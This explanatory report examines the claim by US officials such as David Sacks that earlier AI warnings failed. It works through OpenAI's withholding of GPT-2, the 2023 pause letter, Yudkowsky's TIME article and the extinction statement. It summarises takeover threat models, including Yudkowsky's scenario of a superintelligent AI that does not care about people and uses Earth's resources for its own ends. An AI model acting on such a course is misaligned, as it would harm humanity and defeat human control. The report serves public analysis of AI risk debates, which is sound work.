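# The claim that AI doom predictions have already failed, as used by US policymakers

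## Who says the warnings failed, and how to check the claim

The failed-prediction argument is that earlier warnings about artificial intelligence did not come true, so present warnings deserve little weight. Since 2025, advisers to President Donald Trump and their allies among investors and commentators have used it against proposals to regulate AI in the United States. The warnings run from 2019, when OpenAI held back its text-generating model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, to September 2026, when people inside the leading AI companies spoke publicly about human extinction.

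People in this debate use its terms loosely. A doomer is someone who thinks AI may cause catastrophe. The word is mostly dismissive, and officials also apply it to people who worry about lost jobs or favor regulation. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, up to extinction. "Existential risk," or "x-risk," is the extreme end of that range. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, so the same forecast can be right under one and wrong under another. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff would last days to months, and a slow one would last years.

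### The people and their offices

Most of the statements come from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures and co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. Trump chose him as White House "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). He served as a special government employee, a temporary status, and announced on March 26, 2026 that his time had run out, according to Reuters. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* puts his departure in May, but Reuters reported the announcement on the day he made it. He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which he co-chairs with Michael Kratsios (Fortune, 2026). His statements up to March 2026 are therefore those of a White House official, and the later ones are those of an outside adviser.

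Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sits on the same council, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast page from the Washington think tank CSIS. Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) reports that the first 13 members, whom Trump announced on March 25, 2026, were nearly all current or former chief executives of big technology companies. Andreessen's position differs somewhat from Sacks's. He argues that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, according to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), an episode of his firm's podcast.

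Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, joined the White House in 2025 as senior policy adviser on AI and said the idea of imminent AGI had been "proven wrong". Vice President J.D. Vance has focused more on the motives behind safety rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he advised governments to ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests such a rule. President Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails in September 2026 and called the alarm over AI a "hoax".

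Outside government, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, makes the broadest version of the claim. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) approvingly quotes him describing a "doomsday cult" that has prophesied the end of humanity since the early 2000s.

### What Sacks said was "discredited"

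In a May 2025 episode of *All-In*, Sacks applied the word "discredited" to something narrower than the concerns of the first AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Critics paraphrase this statement more often than any other, usually as a declaration by the hosts that the summit's concerns had been discredited.

The machine transcript of All-In Podcast's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel* labels speakers only by number, but Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan piece that supports Sacks, attributes the surrounding passage to him. Sacks recalled that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had shown a sample of Claude's output that a bioterrorist could supposedly use, that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak took an interest, and that the Bletchley summit followed.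 He then said, "it turns out that that particular output was discredited. It wasn't true."

He called a single demonstration discredited. He did not say who had discredited it or how, and he was vague about the details ("or something like that"). He placed the episode three years back, in 2022, before Anthropic had released Claude to the public. He then immediately allowed that someone might misuse AI to make a bioweapon one day, but his complaint was that the threat had not been imminent.

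A few minutes later he said that the people he was criticizing had scared the public first with bioweapons, then with superintelligence, and "now it's the job loss". This extends the failed-prediction argument to a series of warnings, although he had assessed only the one about bioweapons. He conceded that the risk of a superintelligence beyond human control was above zero. He guessed that the risk of China winning the AI race was 30% and that existential risk was much lower.

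### The policies and the dated statements

Sacks spoke while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which House Republicans had put into Trump's budget bill. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025. On the podcast, Sacks tied his argument to chip exports. The Biden administration had drawn up a "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system for sales of advanced AI chips, and Sacks was promoting partnerships with the Gulf states instead. He said the old policy came from "this doomerism" and had pushed those states toward China.

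The fight over state laws resumed in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order against them. The order called for companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted in Bove (2026), *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. Sacks defended the same position at Davos the next month, warning about 1,200 different state AI laws. By June 2026, a milder order let companies voluntarily share certain advanced models with the government before release, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

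The table sets the main statements beside these policies. One of its sources, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), covers a post by Sacks on X about the rapid takeoff that had supposedly failed to happen. Another, Versolexis, carries an unofficial transcript of Andreessen's interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings.

| Date | Speaker | Words | Warning he rejected | Policy at the time | Source |
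|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Sacks, White House | "that particular output was discredited" | A demonstration that Claude could help a bioterrorist | Moratorium on state AI laws; chip exports to the Gulf | All-In Podcast |
| August 2025 | Sacks, White House | Fearmongering "deeply misguided" (the reporter's paraphrase) | Malevolent AI; heavy job losses | Deregulation under the AI Action Plan of July 2025 | Lichtenberg |
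| January 2026 | Sacks, White House | "fit of pessimism" | None in particular | December 2025 order on state laws | Bove |
| March 2026 | Andreessen, PCAST | "This entire labor displacement thing is 100% incorrect" | Mass job loss | None; he had joined PCAST days before | Versolexis |
| June 2026 | Sacks, PCAST | "we're seeing the exact opposite right now" | An imminent "job apocalypse" | Order on voluntary sharing of models | Fox Business |
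| September 2026 | Sacks, PCAST | "I think this is becoming a panic" | AI as a threat to humanity | Trump's refusal of stronger guardrails | CBS News |

Only the first two rows contain claims that older warnings were wrong. In March and June 2026, Andreessen and Sacks were disputing a forecast about jobs whose deadline was still years away. The January and September remarks describe a public mood. In June, Sacks also said that there was "very little evidence" for an imminent catastrophe and that he was open to evidence. That claim is about what is known now, and it could be right even if nobody had ever made a bad prediction about AI. Much of what is presented as the failed-prediction argument is a claim of this kind, which has to be checked against current evidence rather than anyone's track record.

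The administration has taken at least some warnings seriously. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security in cutting off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company blocked everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Sacks publicly defended the government's decision the next day. That month he also told Fox Business that Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon".

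### Regulatory capture and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Two accusations about motive usually accompany the failed-prediction argument. One is regulatory capture, in which a company seeks rules that will burden its competitors more than itself. On October 14, 2025, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Three weeks later he returned to the theme with Andreessen in a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). In August 2026 he attacked the idea of a federal body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. Part of that attack was about delay rather than motives, since waiting for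 approval would take time and Sacks put the American lead over China at only six to nine months.

The other accusation, which Sacks made in November 2025, is that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" produced the public's distrust of AI. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), the basis for this was work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps organizations concerned with AI risk. She had traced more than $1 billion to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good with their money. The largest was Open Philanthropy, the funding organization of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. As evidence of an effect on opinion, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans saw more benefit than harm in AI.

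Donors may not have caused the polling gap, since the two countries differ in many other ways. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognize. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also objected that most people's worries about AI concern cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. He added that a risk shouldn't be dismissed because some rich people think it is serious.

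Adelstein's second objection separates a speaker's motive from whether the prediction failed. Knowing whether someone stands to gain from a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. Motive gives listeners a reason to discount a warning when they have only the speaker's word to go on, but it matters much less once the named date has passed and anyone can check what happened. People who dismiss the warnings can also be suspected of self-interest. Sacks and Andreessen are technology investors, and Stebbings introduced Andreessen's firm as the manager of more than $90 billion. When the co-host Chamath Palihapitiya suggested in May 2025 that Anthropic's people believed in existential risk only while raising money, Sacks disagreed, saying, "I think they believe it all the time".

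### The older form of the argument

Before officials took it up, the argument had a longer history in debates about the environment and nuclear war. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, applied it to AI in the issue of July 2023. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, lists four prophecies:

- The philosopher Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that the human race might well die out before the end of the century, probably in a nuclear war, and gave odds of three to one against survival.
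- Five years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s.
- S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution forecast in 1970 that 75% of living animal species would be extinct before 2000.
- The petroleum geologist Colin Campbell predicted in 2002 that world oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences up to and possibly including human extinction.

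Bailey concluded from four failed forecasts in other fields that fears about AI deserve "a grain of salt". Sacks pointed to warnings about AI from the same company he was criticizing, whereas Bailey relied on other people's forecasts, so his argument needs the extra premise that doomsayers as a class are unreliable. Four forecasts picked because they failed do little to establish how often such forecasts fail. His more general premise, that humans are terrible at foresight, would also weaken confident forecasts that AI will turn out well. He proposed learning by trial and error, releasing systems and correcting faults as they appear. Whether that works for AI depends on whether the first serious error could be corrected.

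Sacks has since drawn the environmental parallel himself. "AI has become the new climate change," he told Fox Business in June 2026.

### Questions and verdicts

The first step in checking a claimed failure is to find the original wording and who said it. The second is to determine whether it was a dated forecast, a conditional prediction or a precaution. A dated forecast states that a named event will happen, or has a given probability of happening, by a given time. A conditional prediction states that something will follow if a condition is met. A precaution is an action that someone takes because harm is possible, without claiming that harm is likely. The last step is to check whether any deadline has passed and what happened, which can lead to one of five verdicts.

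- Failed: the speaker named an event and a time, the time has passed, and the event did not happen. For a conditional prediction, the condition came about and the consequence did not.
- Borne out: the event happened as the speaker described it, within the time.
- Not yet due: the time has not run out. A forecast with no date also belongs here. Its vagueness is a fault, but the passing of years cannot refute it.
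- Condition never met: the speaker said that one thing would follow from another, and the first has not occurred.
- Not a prediction: the statement was a precaution, a demand for a policy, or a remark that something could happen.

On Bailey's list, Ehrlich and Ripley named events and dates, and their predictions failed. Russell's forecast also failed, but he had given humanity a 25% chance of survival, so its survival counts against him much less than if he had been certain of extinction. Campbell's case is less clear, because the catastrophes he predicted were supposed to result from a peak in production, and Bailey gives no production figures to show that the peak did not come. Sankar quotes a cult's prophecy that AI will end humanity, but the prophecy has no date, so it cannot have failed yet.

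Whether a forecast has failed can depend on its exact wording. In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. On *All-In* that week, Sacks objected to a claim that half of white-collar jobs would go "within two years". His version dropped "entry-level" and cut the outer limit from 2030 to 2027. Neither deadline has passed. The report of 172,000 new jobs in May 2026, which Sacks cited as proof of the opposite, is some evidence against an imminent collapse, but it cannot settle a forecast that runs to 2030. Amodei also said only that the losses "could" happen, which is weaker than predicting that they will.

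The same test applies to Sacks's forecasts. After the Democrats won Congress in November 2026, he put the chance that they would make a major push for AI legislation in the next Congress at "100%". This is a bold forecast with a probability and a deadline of January 2029. He also expects the push to lead eventually to a federal department that must approve frontier models, the most capable at any given time, and through it to a surveillance and censorship state. He set no date for that outcome, and no such department exists.

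The best-known examples of supposed failure are GPT-2, the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, and the fear of deepfakes in the 2024 elections. Commentators cite these examples, but none of the official statements quoted in the table does. In the first 34 minutes of the May 2025 episode, which contain his main attack, Sacks names bioweapons, superintelligence and jobs, but not GPT-2, the pause letter or deepfakes. Bailey wrote only months after the pause letter, and he treats it as a new warning that readers should discount, not as a past failure. Townhall endorses Sankar's attack on doomers but counts deepfakes among the real risks that the law should address. Checking whether the warnings about GPT-2 or in the pause letter failed therefore tests the commentators' case directly, but it bears on Sacks's claims only so far as he relies on the same general pattern.

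## OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019

The oldest warning that commentators cite as a failure dates from February 14, 2019, when OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, announced a text-generating model called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. Seven people wrote the announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director. Both later moved to Anthropic, so the episode is part of the record of the people Sacks accuses of fear-mongering.

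### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 was a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, more than ten times as many as its predecessor had. A user typed an opening and the model continued it, sometimes for a page or more.

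The model could also answer questions, summarize and translate without training for those tasks, though OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described its scores on them as "far from state-of-the-art". It did better on tests closer to plain word prediction. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

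GPT-2's writing was uneven. OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and less often on technical ones. It sometimes described fires burning under water. The most famous sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, took ten attempts, according to *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). OpenAI also trained the model further on Amazon reviews. Users could then request a review by star rating and product category, so fake reviews were technically possible from the start.

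### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

OpenAI said it made the decision because of "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

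The phrase "too dangerous" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. The headline of Cockburn's article in the *Independent* the next day attributed it to the model's creators, although the article quoted only OpenAI's milder language. TechCrunch's headline of February 17, which Charles W. Bailey, Jr. listed on his website, described the model as "considered too dangerous to release" without attributing that judgment to anyone. In November, a headline from *The Verge*, relayed by Slashdot, still attributed the phrase to OpenAI, announcing that the company had published the AI "it Said Was Too Dangerous To Share".

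OpenAI was partly responsible for the misleading headlines. It had briefed selected journalists under embargo, in an email that The Next Web described as half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model and no researcher he knew of had. OpenAI's representatives later said they had not known that GPT-2 was dangerous but had not been sure it was safe. Clark had told MIT Technology Review that his team had found it could generate "malicious-esque content quite easily". Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that releasing the full model would be "irreversible", in a *Verge* article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019). Reporters could fairly write that OpenAI feared the consequences of release, but the headlines presented the danger as an established finding.

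Many researchers objected within days. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) summarized their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known researchers, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, published an open letter urging release. It also published a defense of OpenAI, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

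The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for calling its decision "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means that a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes once the maker has had time to fix it. EFF pointed out that no maker can fix the public's susceptibility to fake news, and that OpenAI had offered "no date or plan for final release". The second point was correct in February, when OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

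### The staged release

In May, OpenAI adopted a plan to publish successively larger versions of GPT-2, monitor how people used each one, and give selected research partners early access to the largest. Synced (2019) dates the public release of the largest version to November 5.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Code for generating text, but no training data |
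| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's output |

OpenAI at first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters. Solaiman and colleagues reported on the release process in August 2019 in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* and revised the paper that November, drawing on work by four university partners.

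Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the samples to imitate a real disinformation campaign, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In a later survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. This was reasonable, because propagandists could already download a version that was nearly as convincing, but the scores don't show that either version was harmless.

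Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that the resulting models could generate propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but in August the company had estimated that a usable system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. At a 5% error rate, a detector would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts, compared with 1,000 at a 0.1% error rate.

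These studies established that misuse was feasible, but in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases. It also warned that it could not see every threat.

Withholding the model also failed to contain the technology. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, recreated GPT-2 and published the result. He argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, since large models were the best tools for spotting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also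 thought the model was too easy to copy for a staged release to help much, but she saw some value in the precedent. Developers at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had already adopted similar approaches for two other models.

By November, other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its staged release schedule to give the field a complete test case. By then, the staged release was mainly practice for releasing more capable systems. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommend staged release, but describes how it can fail. In 2022, Stability AI began by offering only hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the model's weights leaked 12 days later.

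### A precaution with some forecasts attached

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a precaution. It acted because harm was possible, said that it might be wrong, and named no event or date. Its list of misuses describes what people could do with such models. This report classifies both the decision and the list as "not a prediction". Because a statement that something could happen is almost impossible to get wrong, OpenAI can't be charged with a failed forecast, but it can also claim only limited credit if the misuses came later.

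In February 2019, OpenAI anticipated AI writing assistants and more capable dialogue agents, and it expected performance to rise with more computing power and data. All of this has happened. In November it predicted that text generators would be more likely to be misused "if their outputs become more reliable and coherent". Today's models write far more coherently than GPT-2 did, so that condition has been met. Determining whether misuse also became more likely requires looking at how people have used these stronger models.

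### Clark's retrospective

In June 2024, Clark revisited the announcement in issue 375 of his newsletter *Import AI*. He wrote that all the good and bad uses he and his colleagues had listed had occurred, but mostly "with significantly better AI systems that came out far later". What the team had seen as "imminent and significant" turned out to be further off and, so far, less significant. He also wrote that the internet "still has integrity".

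He also thought they had misjudged who would misuse the technology. They had pictured an actor as skilled and well funded as OpenAI, and few such actors exist. Abuse grew when products such as ChatGPT made the models easy for anyone to use. Probably the most disruptive use was one they had not listed, the mass production of low-grade text to make money from sources such as web traffic. The existing incentives of online business drove this use, without any malice.

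Clark's account supports the conditional prediction of November 2019. Misuse came with more reliable models, and it seems to have depended at least as much on convenience as on quality. But he gave no counts of machine-written spam, fake reviews or influence operations, so his account is better evidence that these happened than of how common they were. He was also judging his own work, so his admission that the timing was wrong, which went against his interest, deserves more trust than his assurance that the list was right.

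The timing of misuse matters most for judging GPT-2 itself. While OpenAI withheld GPT-2's full version, an absence of misuse could have meant either that the danger was small or that withholding the model was working. After the full release, anyone could use it. If misuse still came only with much better systems, GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, and releasing it immediately would probably have done little harm.

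Clark suspected that the slow release provoked other researchers into building models of the same class, partly to prove OpenAI wrong, so a faster release might even have led to fewer copies. He also doubted that tighter control would have achieved much. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 to train, doubled it to be conservative, and compared it with a 2024 cost of $250, also doubled. On those figures, the price had fallen by a factor of 200 in five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a comparable model even lower, at around $20.

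Clark concluded from this that people who work on AI may foresee the right risks but have "a poor record" of judging when they will arrive and how severe they will be. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future harms to justify rules today. He said he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, restrict large open-source models or halt development worldwide. He still wanted governments to monitor AI capabilities, as the 2019 announcement had recommended, and thought significant regulation might become necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected.

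### The dispute of March 2025

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, gave the company's later view of the episode. OpenAI had once imagined that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump, but now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. If AGI came suddenly, the company reasoned, a laboratory could prepare only by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and it had approached GPT-2 this way. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the passage with "disproportionate" in place of "outsized" in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, so OpenAI may have softened the wording after publication.

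Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI, accused it of rewriting history. He wrote on X that the release of GPT-2 had been incremental, "with lessons shared at each step", and that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. He said that none of that caution had rested on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported his larger worry that the company was preparing to set a burden of proof that treated concerns as alarmist unless someone could show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

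The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account of the motive. The February announcement describes spam, impersonation and fake news as problems that would grow over time, and does not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. Clark recalled in 2024 that the team had looked at GPT-2 and foreseen the successors that could be made simply by enlarging it, which is a gradual view of progress. OpenAI's version has some support too. In August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that developers of AGI would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating them. By his account the company was practicing for AGI, though it could do so without believing that AGI would arrive suddenly.

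Brundage's description of an incremental release fits the months after May better than February, when OpenAI had announced no further stages. He and OpenAI were partly answering different questions about whether the caution was reasonable. GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than feared, which supports the word "outsized" in hindsight. But in February 2019 nobody had yet measured how convincing its text was or how well software could detect it. Finding out was worth a nine-month delay, although OpenAI could have consulted outside researchers before going to journalists and announced its schedule at the start.

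OpenAI has since changed its tone. In a later post on its website, it said that the present "calls for extreme caution" and that it will unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary.

### Who uses GPT-2 as a failed prediction

No White House official relies on GPT-2 in the statements quoted earlier. OpenAI itself came closest to calling the warning a failure, in its March 2025 post. Clark has made the most careful version of the argument, which he limits to timing and severity. Cruder versions appear in anonymous forum comments that put GPT-2 at the top of lists of models their makers overhyped. Critics of Anthropic's 2026 warnings about its model Claude Mythos have also compared them to the GPT-2 warning.

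Mowshowitz wrote that people will be in serious trouble if they conclude only that OpenAI "looked silly", without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. Based on Clark's evidence, OpenAI identified the right kinds of misuse, but one or more generations of models too early. This is a reason to doubt a laboratory's claim that a danger is imminent, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the danger exists.

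A more damaging criticism is that the episode taught the public to discount laboratories' warnings, whether or not OpenAI had predicted anything. Researchers worried about this at the time. In posts collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear, and Mark Riedl observed that withholding the model made it look more impressive while preventing anyone from checking. The Next Web predicted that the headlines would damage the media's credibility and distort politicians' views. OpenAI's later conduct also gave people reason to suspect self-interest. After withholding GPT-2 on safety grounds, it kept its later language models closed for years, and it had an obvious commercial interest in doing so. In April 2025, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, described a forthcoming open language model as "our first since GPT-2", in a statement reproduced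 by Willison (2025).

The criticism is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of complaints and predictions from people in the field, none of whom measured public trust before and after the episode. People who cite GPT-2 today also tend to remember the headline, so any loss of trust was partly due to a claim that OpenAI had not made. The company could have foreseen this, because it gave reporters an alarming reason for withholding the model without giving independent researchers a way to test it.

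## The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause

In 2019 OpenAI held back one of its own models. Four years later, a much larger group signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22 that asked every AI laboratory to stop training stronger models for six months. The institute, a nonprofit, has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm.

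When the letter made the news on March 29, it had more than 1,100 signatories, according to Fortune (2023). They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion. By May 5 the Future of Life Institute had 27,565 signatures. Its staff wrote the text after consulting outside experts, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Most signatories saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Their signatures therefore show that they supported the request, but little about what each of them expected to happen.

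### The request and its threshold

The signatories asked every laboratory to immediately pause the training of any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The proposal did not require anyone to withdraw existing products or stop AI research in general.

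The letter called for laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also called for governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged a few days later that all this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter did not specify what should happen if the protocols weren't ready in time, but it stated that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive. Applied strictly, that standard could have extended the pause for years.

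The threshold was also vague. The letter did not define "more powerful", and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it had used to train GPT-4. In its FAQ, the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, a measure that the European Union later used in its AI Act. But the institute also restated the request as a pause on models "larger" than GPT-4. That is a different criterion, because a smaller model can outperform a larger one if its developers train it better.

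The signatories wrote that AI with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and they asked four questions about propaganda, jobs, replacement by machines and loss of control. They gave no date or probability for these harms and did not mention extinction. The footnotes cite several works on existential risk, but also a well-known paper that Timnit Gebru co-wrote on the present-day dangers of language models.

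One passage does contain an unqualified prediction. The signatories included in their list of tasks for governments a request for institutions to cope with the "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". They set no deadline and did not define "dramatic", so the prediction counts as not yet due under the verdicts used here.

Journalists and commentators have made the letter sound more definite than it was. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* says the signatories warned that carrying on "would cause" profound risks, but they wrote "can pose". A commentator in TRT World's *Utopian and dystopian scenarios of AI do not lead to concrete regulations* attributed to them a scenario in which superintelligence wipes out humanity. That reading has some basis, but the signatories had only asked a question about nonhuman minds that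 might replace people.

### Two stronger statements from the same spring

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and had been warning about AI for more than two decades. On March 29 he wrote in TIME that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) quoted these words and called them "a prediction of doom".

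Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew how to make an AI care about people, and that a sufficiently intelligent system that did not care would use the Earth's resources for its own ends. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he argued that the first serious failure here would kill everyone. He thought solving the problem could take 30 years or more. He therefore proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a data center outside the agreement. A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing.

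His prediction was conditional. The only future model he named was GPT-5, and he did not predict that it would kill anyone. He wrote that if GPT-5 was as big an advance as GPT-4 had been, nobody could justifiably call such a model "probably not self-aware" any longer. He described the dangerous system as "superhumanly smart", but also as a "too-powerful AI". The second description is harder to check and weakens the main prediction, because a defender could say that any harmless system had not been powerful enough.

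According to a profile in TIME, Yudkowsky also believed there was a 99% chance overall that AI would wipe out humanity. That forecast has no date, so it is not yet due either.

The other statement, released on May 30, was a single sentence. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who headed their companies. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was meant to "open up discussion" of AI's most severe risks.

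The center's own headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the sentence. It compares the size of the risks, while the sentence only ranks AI with nuclear war as a priority. People could also sign without expecting extinction. Amodei, who signed, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

| Statement | Kind of claim | What it would take to refute it | Verdict in October 2026 |
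|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A precaution and a demand for policy | Nothing can refute a request, but critics could show that a pause would cost more than the risk justified | Not a prediction |
| Yudkowsky's TIME article, March 2023 | A conditional prediction | Someone builds a superhumanly smart AI without the safety advances he called for, and humanity survives | Condition never met |
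| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | A demand for policy | Evidence that the risk of extinction is negligible, or too small to rank with pandemics and nuclear war | Not a prediction |

### No pause, and 33 large models

No leading company paused. In September 2023, as the six months were ending, the physicist Max Tegmark, who had organized the letter as the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. Musk had said much the same in June, according to *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023).

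By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, had counted 33 models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes this as "the scale of GPT-4". The count includes GPT-4, which Epoch puts at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the cutoff. A model could therefore be on the list without being more powerful than GPT-4, which was the letter's threshold for the pause.

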